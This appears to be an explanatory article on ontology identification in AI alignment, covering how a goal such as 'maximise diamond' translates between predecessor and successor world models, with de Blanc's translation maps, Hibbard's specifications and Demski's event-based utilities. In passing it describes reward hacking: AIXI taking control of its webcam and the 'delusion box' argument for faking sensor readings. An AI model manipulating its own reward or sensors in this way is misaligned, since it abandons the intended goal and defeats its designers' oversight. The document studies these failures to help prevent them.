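# Comparing the goals of AI systems whose world models use different concepts

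## Why are goals hard to compare when two AI systems use different concepts?

An AI system that pursues a goal in the outside world needs a model of that world and a rule that ranks some states of it above others. The rule refers to items in the model. For example, a chess program's goal concerns kings and squares, and a warehouse robot's concerns parcels and shelves. When a later system takes over the work with a model that contains different items, the old rule may not refer to anything in the new model. It is then not obvious whether the two systems have the same goal. This problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend. Research on it draws on decision theory, the philosophy of science and, more recently, experiments on trained neural networks.

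A *world model* is the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a precise test for the representing part, using a robot vacuum cleaner as its example. A camera turns the real room *w* into an image α(*w*), and the first layers of a neural network turn the image into internal activity *f*₁(α(*w*)). A function φ maps the real room directly to the robot's place on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if another function *g* can read the same place from the internal activity, so that φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))). Both φ and *g* must be simple, because unrestricted functions could extract a "model" from almost anything. The floor plan leaves out nearly everything in the room, and another robot in the same room might use a floor plan that leaves out different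 things.

In computer science, an *ontology* is the set of categories, objects and states that a world model uses to describe the world. A *utility function*, the standard formal stand-in for a goal, assigns each state or outcome a number, with higher numbers for those more wanted. Developers don't write utility functions into present-day language models, whose goals, if they have any, come from training, but utility functions help show why goals are hard to compare across ontologies. If *U* assigns numbers to the states of an old ontology *O*₀, and a new world model uses the states of *O*₁, then *U* may have no value for any state the new system considers. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

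A *predecessor* is an AI system, and its *successor* is a later system that replaces it or that it builds. AI systems are routinely replaced, and they are also starting to help build new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. This trend could end with a system designing its own successor without human help, though the company says that this point has not arrived. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, warns that a revised improvement procedure may bring different preferences with it, so developers must check old guarantees again. To check whether a goal has stayed the same, they need to know what would count as the same goal.

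### A machine that makes diamond

Much of the literature uses the example of an AI system whose goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. This goal looks easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The example is designed to avoid the vagueness of human values, so anything that goes wrong must have another cause. Its fullest treatment is Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia started by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

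Suppose the predecessor's model consists of classical atoms. Each atom is a record with an element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts every atom numbered 6 whose list contains exactly four atoms numbered 6. A programmer can read this formula, and it is correct in this model.

The successor's model has records for nuclei and electrons but none for carbon atoms. A chemist would know that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and that a bond consists of shared electrons. The formula doesn't include this information, so it searches for type-6 records, finds none, and returns 0 however much diamond the world contains.

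According to Arbital, a system in that position might act for the sake of a world it considers almost certainly unreal. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.999 to the nuclear world, where every action scores zero, and 0.001 to a world of basic atoms in which something produces misleading evidence of nuclei. The expected utility of an action *a* is then 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × *U*(*a*), where *U*(*a*) is the amount of diamond that *a* would yield in the atomic world. The first term is the same for every action, so the second determines which action the system chooses. The atomic world could be, for example, a universe of classical atoms containing a giant computer that simulates quantum physics. Arbital does not predict what the system's behavior would look like from outside.

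### Four ways in which ontologies differ

Some mismatches between ontologies are more harmful than others, depending on whether each state of the successor's model determines which state of the predecessor's model obtains. If it does, the old goal is well defined in the new ontology, because each new state can be given the number that the goal assigns to the corresponding old state. If a new state is compatible with two old states that have different numbers, the goal is undefined for that new state until someone specifies how to assign it a number.

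*Refinement*, in which each new category lies wholly inside an old one, passes this test. The philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) gives the example of one model that describes water as a collection of molecules and another that describes it as hydrogen and oxygen atoms. A statement that links the two vocabularies translates a goal about water from one model to the other. Philosophers of science call such a statement a bridge law.

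Values carried over from old concepts to finer ones may not be the values anyone wants. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) imagines an arborist and a baker in dispute over a rare orange. At first each sees two options: divide it, or fight over the whole fruit and risk getting none. On reflection, they see that "divide it" covers two divisions, one in which the arborist gets the seeds and the baker the rind, and another in which they get the reverse. In the paper's framework, the value of a coarse option equals the expected value of its parts, *U*(*A*) = E[*q u*₁ + (1 − *q*) *u*₂], where *q* is the probability of one part given *A*, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the parts. If the arborist values the seeds at 10 and the rind at 0 and thinks the two divisions equally likely, "divide it" is worth 5. A successor that assigns 5 to both divisions has a well-defined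 goal, but it is indifferent between outcomes that the arborist values at 10 and 0. Similarly, once the diamond maker's model distinguishes the isotopes of carbon, there is a question of whether diamonds made of different isotopes should have the same value.

A *coarser* successor merges old categories. For example, it might track tonnes of solid carbon without separating diamond from graphite. A tonne of solid carbon could be all diamond or none, so an old goal that counts diamond has no definite value there. Averaging would give it one, but the right weights depend on what the system does, since different furnaces produce different mixtures. *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* (2013), on changing the level of detail in probabilistic models, similarly requires judgements about the relative weights of the new distinctions when a state is split. Merging does no harm where the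 old goal assigned the merged states the same value. For instance, a count of diamond is unaffected if the successor stops tracking which way a crystal faces.

Categories can also *cut across* each other, overlapping without either containing the other. A successor might sort materials into hard clear crystals and everything else. The first class includes most gem diamond but also clear silicon carbide, and it excludes black industrial diamond. A description in these terms doesn't determine how much four-bonded carbon there is, so the goal is not well defined unless the successor keeps enough other detail to sort its crystals again. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives an everyday example of a person who values "warmth" and counts both the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as warmth. The physicist's category of fast-moving particles includes the fireplace but not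 the chili, and it also includes the thin gas at the top of the atmosphere, which would not feel warm.

Finally, the successor may *drop* a category without replacing it. The example on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, is a believer whose aims rested on faith in God and who then loses that faith. Pärnpuu mentions a system told to find someone's sister when there is no sister. A better formula would not find her, and the goal is not well defined unless someone decides what it should now require.

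The diamond maker's case could be classed as either a refinement or a dropped category. Carbon has vanished according to the formula, but carbon atoms still exist physically, and the model has only stopped treating them as basic. Arbital discusses the same ambiguity for heat. Someone who learns that heat is the motion of particles can conclude either that heat does not exist or that it was moving particles all along. Arbital recommends keeping the old value by default, but presents this as a norm about how one ought to respond, so a designer cannot assume that a successor will follow it.

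A change of ontology can also combine two kinds of change. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) recounts a distinction by the economists Karni and Vierø between refining existing possibilities and expanding the set to include new ones. Moving from atoms to nuclei describes a stone in finer detail, but it also adds states such as the interior of a star, where nuclei and electrons move separately and no arrangement of classical atoms fits. The old utility function never covered those states, so giving them zero diamond adds to the goal, even though it seems plainly right.

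### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Someone has to be able to read both ontologies to sort a mismatch into one of these kinds. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the task of finding a goal's ontology inside a given world model *ontology identification*. Arbital distinguishes two difficulties in this task.

*Unknown substrate* means not knowing what the world consists of. Carbon has a nucleus with six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something nobody has found. A definition of diamond at any of these levels relies on theories of physics that may change, and people have known about quantum fields for less than a century.

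*Unknown representation* is the problem of not knowing where diamond is represented in a model, even when the programmer knows exactly what diamond is. A programmer who inspects a learned model sees numbers. In *Ontology identification*, a LessWrong tutorial on the problem, the programmer shows the system graphite, buckytubes and a diamond through a webcam and watches which parts of the model become active. The system then revises its internal format to save computation, so the programmer has to start again. The tutorial describes this as binding a goal to an unknown map, whereas the problem of unknown substrate involves unknown territory.

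Either difficulty can occur alone. The model made of atom records is easy to read but wrong about physics, and another model could have all its physics right but be unreadable. The extreme case of unreadability is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, which considers every program that might generate its sense data. The only part of such a program with a known meaning is its output, such as the predicted signal from a webcam. A programmer who wants diamond can therefore only ask AIXI for pictures of diamond, which it can supply by taking control of the webcam.

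Both Arbital and LessWrong expect a more efficient representation to cause trouble long before new physics does. A real system cannot store every atom, so it uses several levels of description, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and benefits from making its descriptions more compact. Suppose a successor has exactly the same physics as its predecessor but stores a three-gram stone as a single entry: diamond lattice, three grams, few flaws. It can calculate the number of atoms, about 1.5 × 10²³, whenever a task requires it. But the old formula looks for atom records, finds none and returns 0. A system that learns can find more compact descriptions all the time, while revisions of fundamental physics are rare. Nobody has measured the two rates, but the argument needs only a rough difference between them, which seems safe to assume.

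Goals can survive some changes in concepts. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they model, points out that everything humans value exists in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs. Human values therefore survive radical changes in low-level knowledge. For the same reason, a goal attached to "that hard sparkling stuff" would survive the discovery of the nucleus. It might not survive a reorganisation of the high-level model itself, which a search for efficiency can also cause.

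Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the discussion under Arbital's article. He argued that the difficulty comes from writing the goal by hand. A system that learned from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to could use the same learning to find programmers again under a new physical theory, so it wouldn't need a new formula after every change. This objection carries more weight now that developers train large models instead of coding their goals. However, it doesn't establish that the successor's learning picks out the same things as the predecessor's, which still has to be checked to compare their goals.

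### What "the same goal" could mean

Keeping a predecessor's goal can mean keeping the same formula, ranking outcomes the same way, making the same choices, or having a goal that refers to the same things in the world. The diamond maker example shows that a successor can do one of these without doing the others.

Comparing the text of two systems' goal formulas is easy but reveals little about whether their goals match. A successor that copies the old count word for word passes this comparison, but then scores every world at 0. If it also renumbers its objects so that 6 stands for water molecules, the same formula makes it seek clusters of water. A successor that counts six-proton nuclei sharing electrons with four others of the same kind fails the comparison, even though it does what the programmers wanted.

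Two goals can be compared by how they rank outcomes, regardless of how they are worded. The exact numbers matter less because, as London and Mohseni note, standard arguments in decision theory fix a utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the preferences it represents. For example, it makes no difference whether diamond is counted in grams or in atoms. Other changes preserve the ranking of guaranteed outcomes but still alter behaviour when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the predecessor values *n* diamonds at *n* and the successor values them at *n*². Both prefer more diamonds to fewer. Offered either 60 diamonds for certain or an even chance of 100 or none, the predecessor compares 60 with an expected 50 and takes the 60, while the successor compares 3,600 with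 an expected 5,000 and gambles. Comparing rankings also requires a common list of outcomes, which different ontologies do not provide.

An outsider can observe a system's choices, but those choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goal. Suppose the predecessor's model gives press A a 90% chance of producing a kilogram of diamond and press B a 50% chance, so it uses A. The successor, which can calculate what the electrons do under pressure, finds that A mostly yields graphite and succeeds only 20% of the time, so it uses B. Both systems want diamond equally, and the successor chooses differently only because it knows more. If we looked at choices alone, we would wrongly conclude that the goal had changed. We could also miss a real change. In a workshop where diamond is the only hard clear crystal, a successor that wants any hard clear crystal will act just like one that wants diamond,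 and the difference will show only when another such crystal, such as cheap silicon carbide, becomes available.

Caring about the same things in the world is closest to what builders want. In Yudkowsky's framing, which Pärnpuu reports, the system should optimise for the same external facts even as it changes how it represents the world. Two systems can care about the same things but want different amounts, as when one wants a tonne of diamond and no more while the other wants all it can get. This sense of sharing a goal is also the hardest to check, because anyone identifying a thing in the world has to use some model, whether the predecessor's, the successor's or a human observer's. The three models will usually agree about a stone on a table, but where they divide the world differently, an observer needs a rule for matching one model's states to another's before comparing the goals.

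## How can a goal be translated from one world model to another?

A designer could avoid matching the states of different models by defining the goal over something that doesn't change with the model. A robot that revises its model of physics keeps the same camera and motors, so a goal about camera images keeps its meaning. AIXI has such a goal. Each of its observations includes a reward number, and it chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, so it never has to decide what counts as carbon. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives AIXI a more general class of utility functions, but they still assign values to histories of the agent's interaction with its environment.

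De Blanc rejects this approach because builders want an agent to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent that cares about the signal may try to manipulate whatever produces it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) presents Ring and Orseau's argument for how this could happen. Suppose the agent might have a "delusion box", a device that replaces its sensor readings with any it chooses. With the box it gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and without the box it gets, for example, 0.8 on average. If *p* is the agent's probability that the box exists, trying to use the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*), assuming full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore prefers the box once *p* exceeds 5/6, and if the box exists, exploring can raise *p* above that level.

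### De Blanc's translation map

De Blanc keeps the goal defined in terms of the world model and translates it when the model changes. A programmer writes a first ontology and its utility function by hand, and an automatic procedure extends the utility function to other ontologies the agent might adopt. The paper simplifies this to one old ontology, *O*₀, and one new one, *O*₁.

Both are finite-state models, each with a fixed list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. Each action *x* has a transition matrix *T*ˣ, whose column for a given state gives the probability of moving from there to each state. An output matrix *A* also has one column per state, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in that state. De Blanc assumes that the two models share the same actions and the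 same possible readings.

A *translation map*, φ, matches each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The new utility function is then *U*′(*x*) = *U*(φ(*x*)), where *x* is a new state and the right-hand side is an expected value. For example, if φ assigns probability 0.7 to an old state worth 10 and 0.3 to an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 7. The map runs from new to old because the agent needs a value for each new state.

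The difficulty is in choosing φ. De Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the models, so the names of the states are irrelevant. If the models have the same structure, φ should pair up their states accordingly, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should nearly do so. To make this measurable, de Blanc adds a second map from old states to new ones, called ψ here. (The paper calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) The two maps should let each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation:

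1. Translate a new state into old states with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the result back with ψ and compare it with the new model's own prediction.

In symbols, ψ*T*₀ˣφ should be close to *T*₁ˣ, and φ*T*₁ˣψ should be close to *T*₀ˣ, for every action *x*, with the matrices applied from right to left. The models should also make similar predictions about what the sensors will show, so *A*₀φ should be close to *A*₁, and *A*₁ψ should be close to *A*₀.

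De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ), which is the penalty for using the probabilities *Q* when *P* is correct. It is zero if the two are identical and infinite if *Q* rules out something that *P* allows. If *P* is certain of an outcome to which *Q* gives probability 0.5, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and ψ are those that minimise

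Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ‖ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁‖*A*₀φ) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀ˣ‖φ*T*₁ˣψ) + *D*(*A*₀‖*A*₁ψ).

The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix dimensions incompatible. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* asked why the paper uses this divergence, which is asymmetric in that *D*(*P*‖*Q*) generally differs from *D*(*Q*‖*P*). The asymmetry is less of a problem here because swapping the two models, along with their maps, leaves the total unchanged. But a different measure could favour a different map, and the paper doesn't justify its choice. Adding up the columns also gives every state equal weight, so a mistake about a state the agent almost never visits counts as much as a mistake about one it visits often.

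### A corridor with five places

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four places have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. It should naturally still aim for the right end, though de Blanc concedes that one could argue, less plausibly, for stopping one step short.

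To find the maps, a hill-climbing program starts from random values, makes small changes and keeps those that reduce the total. This can end in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a quite different one would be better. The program found several. The best result of ten runs gave this φ, where each column shows how one new place divides among the old ones:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
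|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The corresponding ψ, from old places to new ones, was:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

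Only new place 5 corresponds to the old right end, so the translated utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, as one would hope. To the sensors, new place 4 looks like neither end, while old place 4 looks like the right end. If φ matched new place 4 to the old right end with probability *w*, the sensor penalty would include −log(1 − *w*), which grows without limit as *w* approaches 1. This rules out the translation in which the agent stops one step short.

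Goals about the middle of the corridor translate less exactly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, its new utilities would be 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. New place 3 would be worth about half as much as new place 2 only because it behaves about as much like old place 2 as like old place 3. Whether to divide value this way when an old concept has two possible counterparts in the new model is partly a value judgment.

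The two models also simulate each other rather poorly. If the agent is in new place 2 and moves right, the new model predicts place 3 with certainty. The old model moves the agent from old place 2 to old place 3, which ψ translates as new place 3 with probability 0.283 and new place 4 with probability 0.715. The simulated agent tends to overshoot because the old corridor is too short. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old places, which return to themselves with probability 0.85 or more, but the new middle place does so with probability only 0.276.

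The penalties for the published matrices add up to about 6.9 with natural logarithms, and the sensor terms contribute less than 0.02 of that. The goal translated well despite this misfit because it concerned a place that the sensors identify, so the total is hard to use as a warning that a translation has failed. A warning seems necessary because the procedure always returns a map, even for two models that have little in common. The alignment researcher Abram Demski argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2021) that two ontologies may have no good translation between them, and that a method should then fail gracefully instead of settling for the best available.

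De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. The two corridor maps have 40 entries in total, while the maps between two models with a thousand states each would need two million. The local optima may be a worse problem, because two runs that start from different random values can end with different maps and so could give the same agent different goals.

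### States that behave alike

Even a perfect search would leave some goals undetermined. Suppose two states of the old model, *a* and *b*, are interchangeable. They produce the same sensor readings, every action is as likely to lead to one as to the other from any third state, and each action has the same effects in *a* as in *b*, except that *a* and *b* are swapped. Let *P* be the matrix that swaps them. Then *PT*₀ˣ*P* = *T*₀ˣ for every action *x*, and *A*₀*P* = *A*₀.

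If we replace φ with *P*φ and ψ with ψ*P*, the old model's simulation of the new one becomes ψ*PT*₀ˣ*P*φ, which equals the original ψ*T*₀ˣφ. Its sensor predictions, *A*₀*P*φ, still equal *A*₀φ. In the two terms that test the new model's simulation of the old one, the swap only reorders the entries of both matrices in the same way, so the divergences stay the same. The two pairs of maps therefore fit equally well, but wherever the first gives a new state the value of *a*, the second gives it the value of *b*. If *a* and *b* have different values under the goal, we can't tell from the structure of the models which translation is right.

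For example, suppose the old model contains two kinds of sealed box, one holding diamond and worth 1, the other holding glass and worth 0. According to this model, nothing the agent does will ever reveal which is which. The new model also has two kinds of sealed box, but it predicts that one kind rattles when shaken. The old model contains no information about rattling, so we can't use it to tell whether the rattling boxes hold diamond. If the map matches rattling boxes to diamond, the agent collects those, and under the opposite map it collects the silent ones. A map that divides each new box evenly between the two old ones avoids an arbitrary choice, but it makes every box worth 0.5, so the agent no longer prefers diamond to glass.

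The ambiguity makes no difference if the new model also treats the boxes as alike and the agent starts out thinking both kinds equally likely, because every plan then has the same chance of ending with diamond as with glass. The choice of map matters once the new model can distinguish things that the old one could not, as better models often can.

De Blanc's method does not use labels such as "diamond" and "glass" to match states in the old model to states in the new one, and a learned model may not have any labels. The method holds only the actions and the sensor readings fixed between the models. De Blanc rejected sense data as the content of a goal, but the method still depends on them to work out what the goal refers to. A successor with a different camera would not have the same sensor readings, and the paper leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors are replaced.

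### Objections to the translated goal

Colthurst (2013) makes two objections to de Blanc's method. The smaller one is that an agent rarely needs to construct φ, because the evidence that changes its ontology usually supplies the map. For instance, special relativity replaced an unlimited range of velocities with one bounded by the speed of light, and it also explained how to combine velocities in the new range and how to turn accelerations into new velocities. A physicist who accepts the theory therefore also learns how the old descriptions relate to the new ones.

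This seems right for an agent that revises its own theory and remembers why. It helps less when developers train a successor from scratch, because the successor may learn its concepts from data instead of deriving them from its predecessor's.

Colthurst's larger objection is that *U*(φ(*x*)) may not be what the agent wants, even if φ is correct. Suppose an agent believes the world is a line with positions 0 to 9, and it values position *x* at *x*. It then discovers there are 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that each old position covers ten new ones. The translated utility function is a staircase in which positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, so the agent has no reason to go beyond 90, although it originally wanted to get as far along the line as possible. A smooth function such as *x*/10 seems closer to the original goal.

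A commenter replied that φ is probabilistic in de Blanc's paper, so the translated values need not jump. In the corridor example, if the four old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the fitted map would give the five new ones values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, without a jump. But this smoothness comes from how the models fit together, not from what the agent cares about. If the agent's goal were to be on the correct side of a boundary, the same blending would blur a distinction that should stay sharp.

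Colthurst's own proposal starts with a prior over utility functions, which assigns each one a plausibility before any translation. The agent then picks the most plausible function for which the values of the new states within each old state average to the old state's value. In the example, the average of *x*/10 over positions 0 to 9 is 0.45, and the old value was 0. Subtracting 0.45 from every value satisfies the condition exactly without affecting the agent's choices.

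Colthurst calls the preferences behind such a prior *meta-preferences*. They might favour utility functions that are simple, that respect the symmetries of the world, or that give similar values to states that can be reached from each other in a few actions. The designer has to supply these meta-preferences because the models don't determine them. Suppose a robot prefers a guaranteed amount of one resource to an even chance of double that amount, and later discovers a second resource. Its preference about the first doesn't determine whether it should be equally risk-averse about the second. Colthurst sees no predetermined right answer, but warns that designers who haven't considered the question may get behaviour they don't expect.

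Another way to avoid the problem is to build an agent that never abandons its first ontology. If its designers write both its prior probabilities and its utility function in one ontology, every hypothesis it can consider belongs to that ontology. Surprising evidence will either increasingly confuse the agent or lead it to model the surprising things out of things in its original ontology. For example, an agent that can only imagine four-place corridors might conclude that its wheels sometimes slip. In a more elaborate case, Arbital's diamond maker imagines classical atoms forming a computer that simulates quantum physics.

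An agent with a fixed ontology always has a well-defined utility function, but that function may no longer correspond to reality as the agent's designers intended. Fixing the ontology also doesn't help compare the agent's goal with that of a successor whose developers gave it different concepts.

### Goals as descriptions to be matched

In Hibbard's solution to the delusion box, the agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model. Since nobody knows in advance what the model will contain, the designer writes the goal as a *specification*, a description for the agent to match to some structure in the model.

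In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three on-off variables that usually pass through a cycle of seven patterns, with a 1% chance of a random error at each step. Two sensors show two of the variables. The agent can overwrite both readings with values of its choice, which gives it a simple delusion box. It scores 1 whenever a certain one of its actions equals "the environment variable that is not observed" by either sensor. Two on-off variables have only four combinations and cannot explain a cycle of seven, so the agent infers a third variable. This variable fits the quoted description, and from then on the agent's score depends on predicting it. Overwriting the sensors would make those predictions worse, so the agent has a reason not to.

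A second example shows how much an agent would lose by overwriting its sensor. The goal is to predict a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step. An agent that keeps watching the variable is right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. An agent that overwrites its sensor scores 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep observing also disappears if the environment is deterministic and the agent already has an accurate model, because it can predict everything without looking.

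A specification helps with translation because the designer can write it before either model exists. Each system matches it to its own model, so nobody has to construct a map between the two models. A specification can contain text, images, sounds or mathematical descriptions. In Hibbard's example, the goal gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find both John Smith and health in whatever model it has learned.

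If the agent's model keeps changing, the match may change too. Deciding what an old goal's terms should refer to in a new ontology is called *rebinding*. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for matching specifications exist and does not discuss their details, so most of the difficulty of ontology identification remains. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching. A specification may also match several things. For instance, photographs of diamonds could match a successor's category of hard clear crystals as well as they match diamond. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications flexible enough to find a match, but flexibility also makes a wrong match more likely.

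Hibbard also proves that such an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts future utility at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or alter its program, and that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. However, the utility function in this proof includes the matching procedure. The agent can therefore keep the function unchanged and still pursue something different after its model changes, because the same specification can match a different structure in the new model.

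### Assigning value to events

De Blanc and Hibbard both calculate utility from the states of a model. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski questions a common version of this idea, which he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and the utility function is a computable rule that gives each world a number. An agent that values beauty then needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of particles, and it needs a new function if it learns that the world does not consist of particles.

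Demski prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, which assigns values directly to *events*. An event is something that may or may not be the case, such as "there is a diamond in the box", and it can leave most of the world undescribed. The framework doesn't need complete worlds, and even assumes that the agent can always divide an event further by adding detail. Events about quarks are no more fundamental than events about tables, since the agent infers both from experience. As in London and Mohseni's framework, the value of an event must be the average of the values of the separate ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities.

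A second argument for assigning values to events is that some utility functions over worlds can't be computed. For example, an agent might get 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that examines a world day by day can never establish that the button stays unpressed forever, so it can't compute this utility function. An agent that values events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can update each day. A reviewer of the essay replied that this probability can be uncomputable too, for example if the button is pressed when a randomly chosen program halts. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

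An agent that assigns values to events can keep its old values when it learns new concepts. Suppose it values "there is a diamond in the box" at 10 and then learns to distinguish diamonds made of carbon-12 from diamonds made of carbon-13. The original event keeps its value of 10, and the agent adds two new events that divide it. The agent needs no translation map as long as it can tell that the two new events together make up the old one.

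However, more than one set of new values satisfies the averaging rule. Suppose the agent expects 99% of diamonds to be carbon-12 and 1% to be carbon-13. It could value both kinds at 10, or it could value carbon-12 diamonds at 10.1 and carbon-13 diamonds at 0.1, since 0.99 × 10.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 10. An agent with either set of values would value an unidentified diamond at 10 as long as it expects that ratio. If half of the available diamonds turn out to be carbon-13, an agent with the first set would still value an unidentified diamond at 10, but an agent with the second would value it at 5.1.

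Research on decision-making under changing concepts leaves a similar gap. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, uses six axioms to derive rules for revising utilities and probabilities. Under one rule, the utilities of outcomes that survive a change of concepts can change only by a positive affine transformation. The rule does not restrict the utility of a new outcome. An outcome split into finer ones does not count as surviving, so the rule imposes no restriction if a new ontology redescribes everything.

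The reviewer of Demski's essay agreed that ontology is a real problem but thought the framework offered at most a hint of a solution. A full solution would need to specify the language in which the agent constructs its events and explain how observations change the events' values. The reviewer also pointed out that one can keep utility functions by defining them over high-level concepts, such as human welfare, instead of microscopic physics. An agent that uses several models at once poses a further difficulty, because the averaging rule assumes a single consistent set of probabilities, while *Embedded Agency* notes that models at different levels of detail may seriously contradict each other.

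Demski's *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a post about training a strong model on data from a weaker one, returns to the relation between old and new events. It considers a strong model in which every event of the weak model has a counterpart that makes the same predictions about tokens, the pieces of text both models observe. This condition again matches events by their predictions about shared data, so two events that predict the same text could swap counterparts and still satisfy it.

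Having counterparts of the weak model's hypotheses also doesn't guarantee that the strong model can reproduce everything the weak one does. Demski's example is a weak model that assigns equal probability to a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. If someone samples each toss separately from this model, the results look like tosses of a fair coin. The strong model may have no fair-coin hypothesis, even though it has counterparts of the other two.

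The post suggests treating the old model as limited evidence instead of copying it. A claim from the old model might double the odds of a proposition, for instance from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 2/3 to 4/5. The old model's total influence would be capped, so generating more data from it could not force the new model to imitate its mistakes. Demski mentions quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with health, as a simple model of human values that an AI system might learn from in this way. The post does not define a measure of influence, and the cap would depend on how much the designer trusts the old model.

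## What happens to a goal when an old concept splits or disappears?

After translation, several versions of a goal can be equally consistent with the old one, and rebinding means choosing between them. How hard this is depends on what happened to the old concept. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification covers many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. The problem is fairly mild when an old concept splits into several new ones, and harder when the new model has no basic item that corresponds to the old concept.

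### Two kinds of carbon

Suppose the predecessor is the diamond maker that counts carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its model contains only one kind of carbon. The successor's model distinguishes carbon atoms by their number of neutrons. About 98.9% of natural carbon is carbon-12, which has six neutrons, and about 1.1% is carbon-13, which has seven. The two isotopes form the same bonds, and diamond can consist of either.

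The successor's designers could have it count both isotopes or only carbon-12. Counting only carbon-12 can mean more than one thing, because the definition of diamond mentions carbon twice, for the atom being counted and for its neighbours. A strict version counts a carbon-12 atom only if its four neighbours are also carbon-12. If the isotopes are randomly mixed, an atom in natural diamond has a probability of 0.989⁵, or about 0.946, of being counted. The table shows the resulting counts in units of a fixed number of carbon atoms.

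| Stone | Both isotopes | Carbon-12 atoms only | Carbon-12 with four carbon-12 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units of natural diamond | 1,000 | 989 | 946 |
| 100 units of pure carbon-12 diamond | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 units of pure carbon-13 diamond | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The counts for natural diamond are always in the same proportion, so they differ only in scale. As long as all diamond has the natural mixture, successors with these three goals will behave identically, and no test of their behaviour can tell them apart. Suppose a successor can choose either 100 units of pure carbon-13 diamond or one unit of natural diamond. A successor that counts both isotopes takes the 100 units. One that counts only carbon-12 takes the natural diamond, because it values that unit at 0.989 and the carbon-13 diamond at 0.

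The predecessor could not express a preference between isotopes, so neither successor contradicts any preference the predecessor could express. The averaging rule also permits both goals, as long as the narrower goal values each carbon-12 atom at slightly more than 1.

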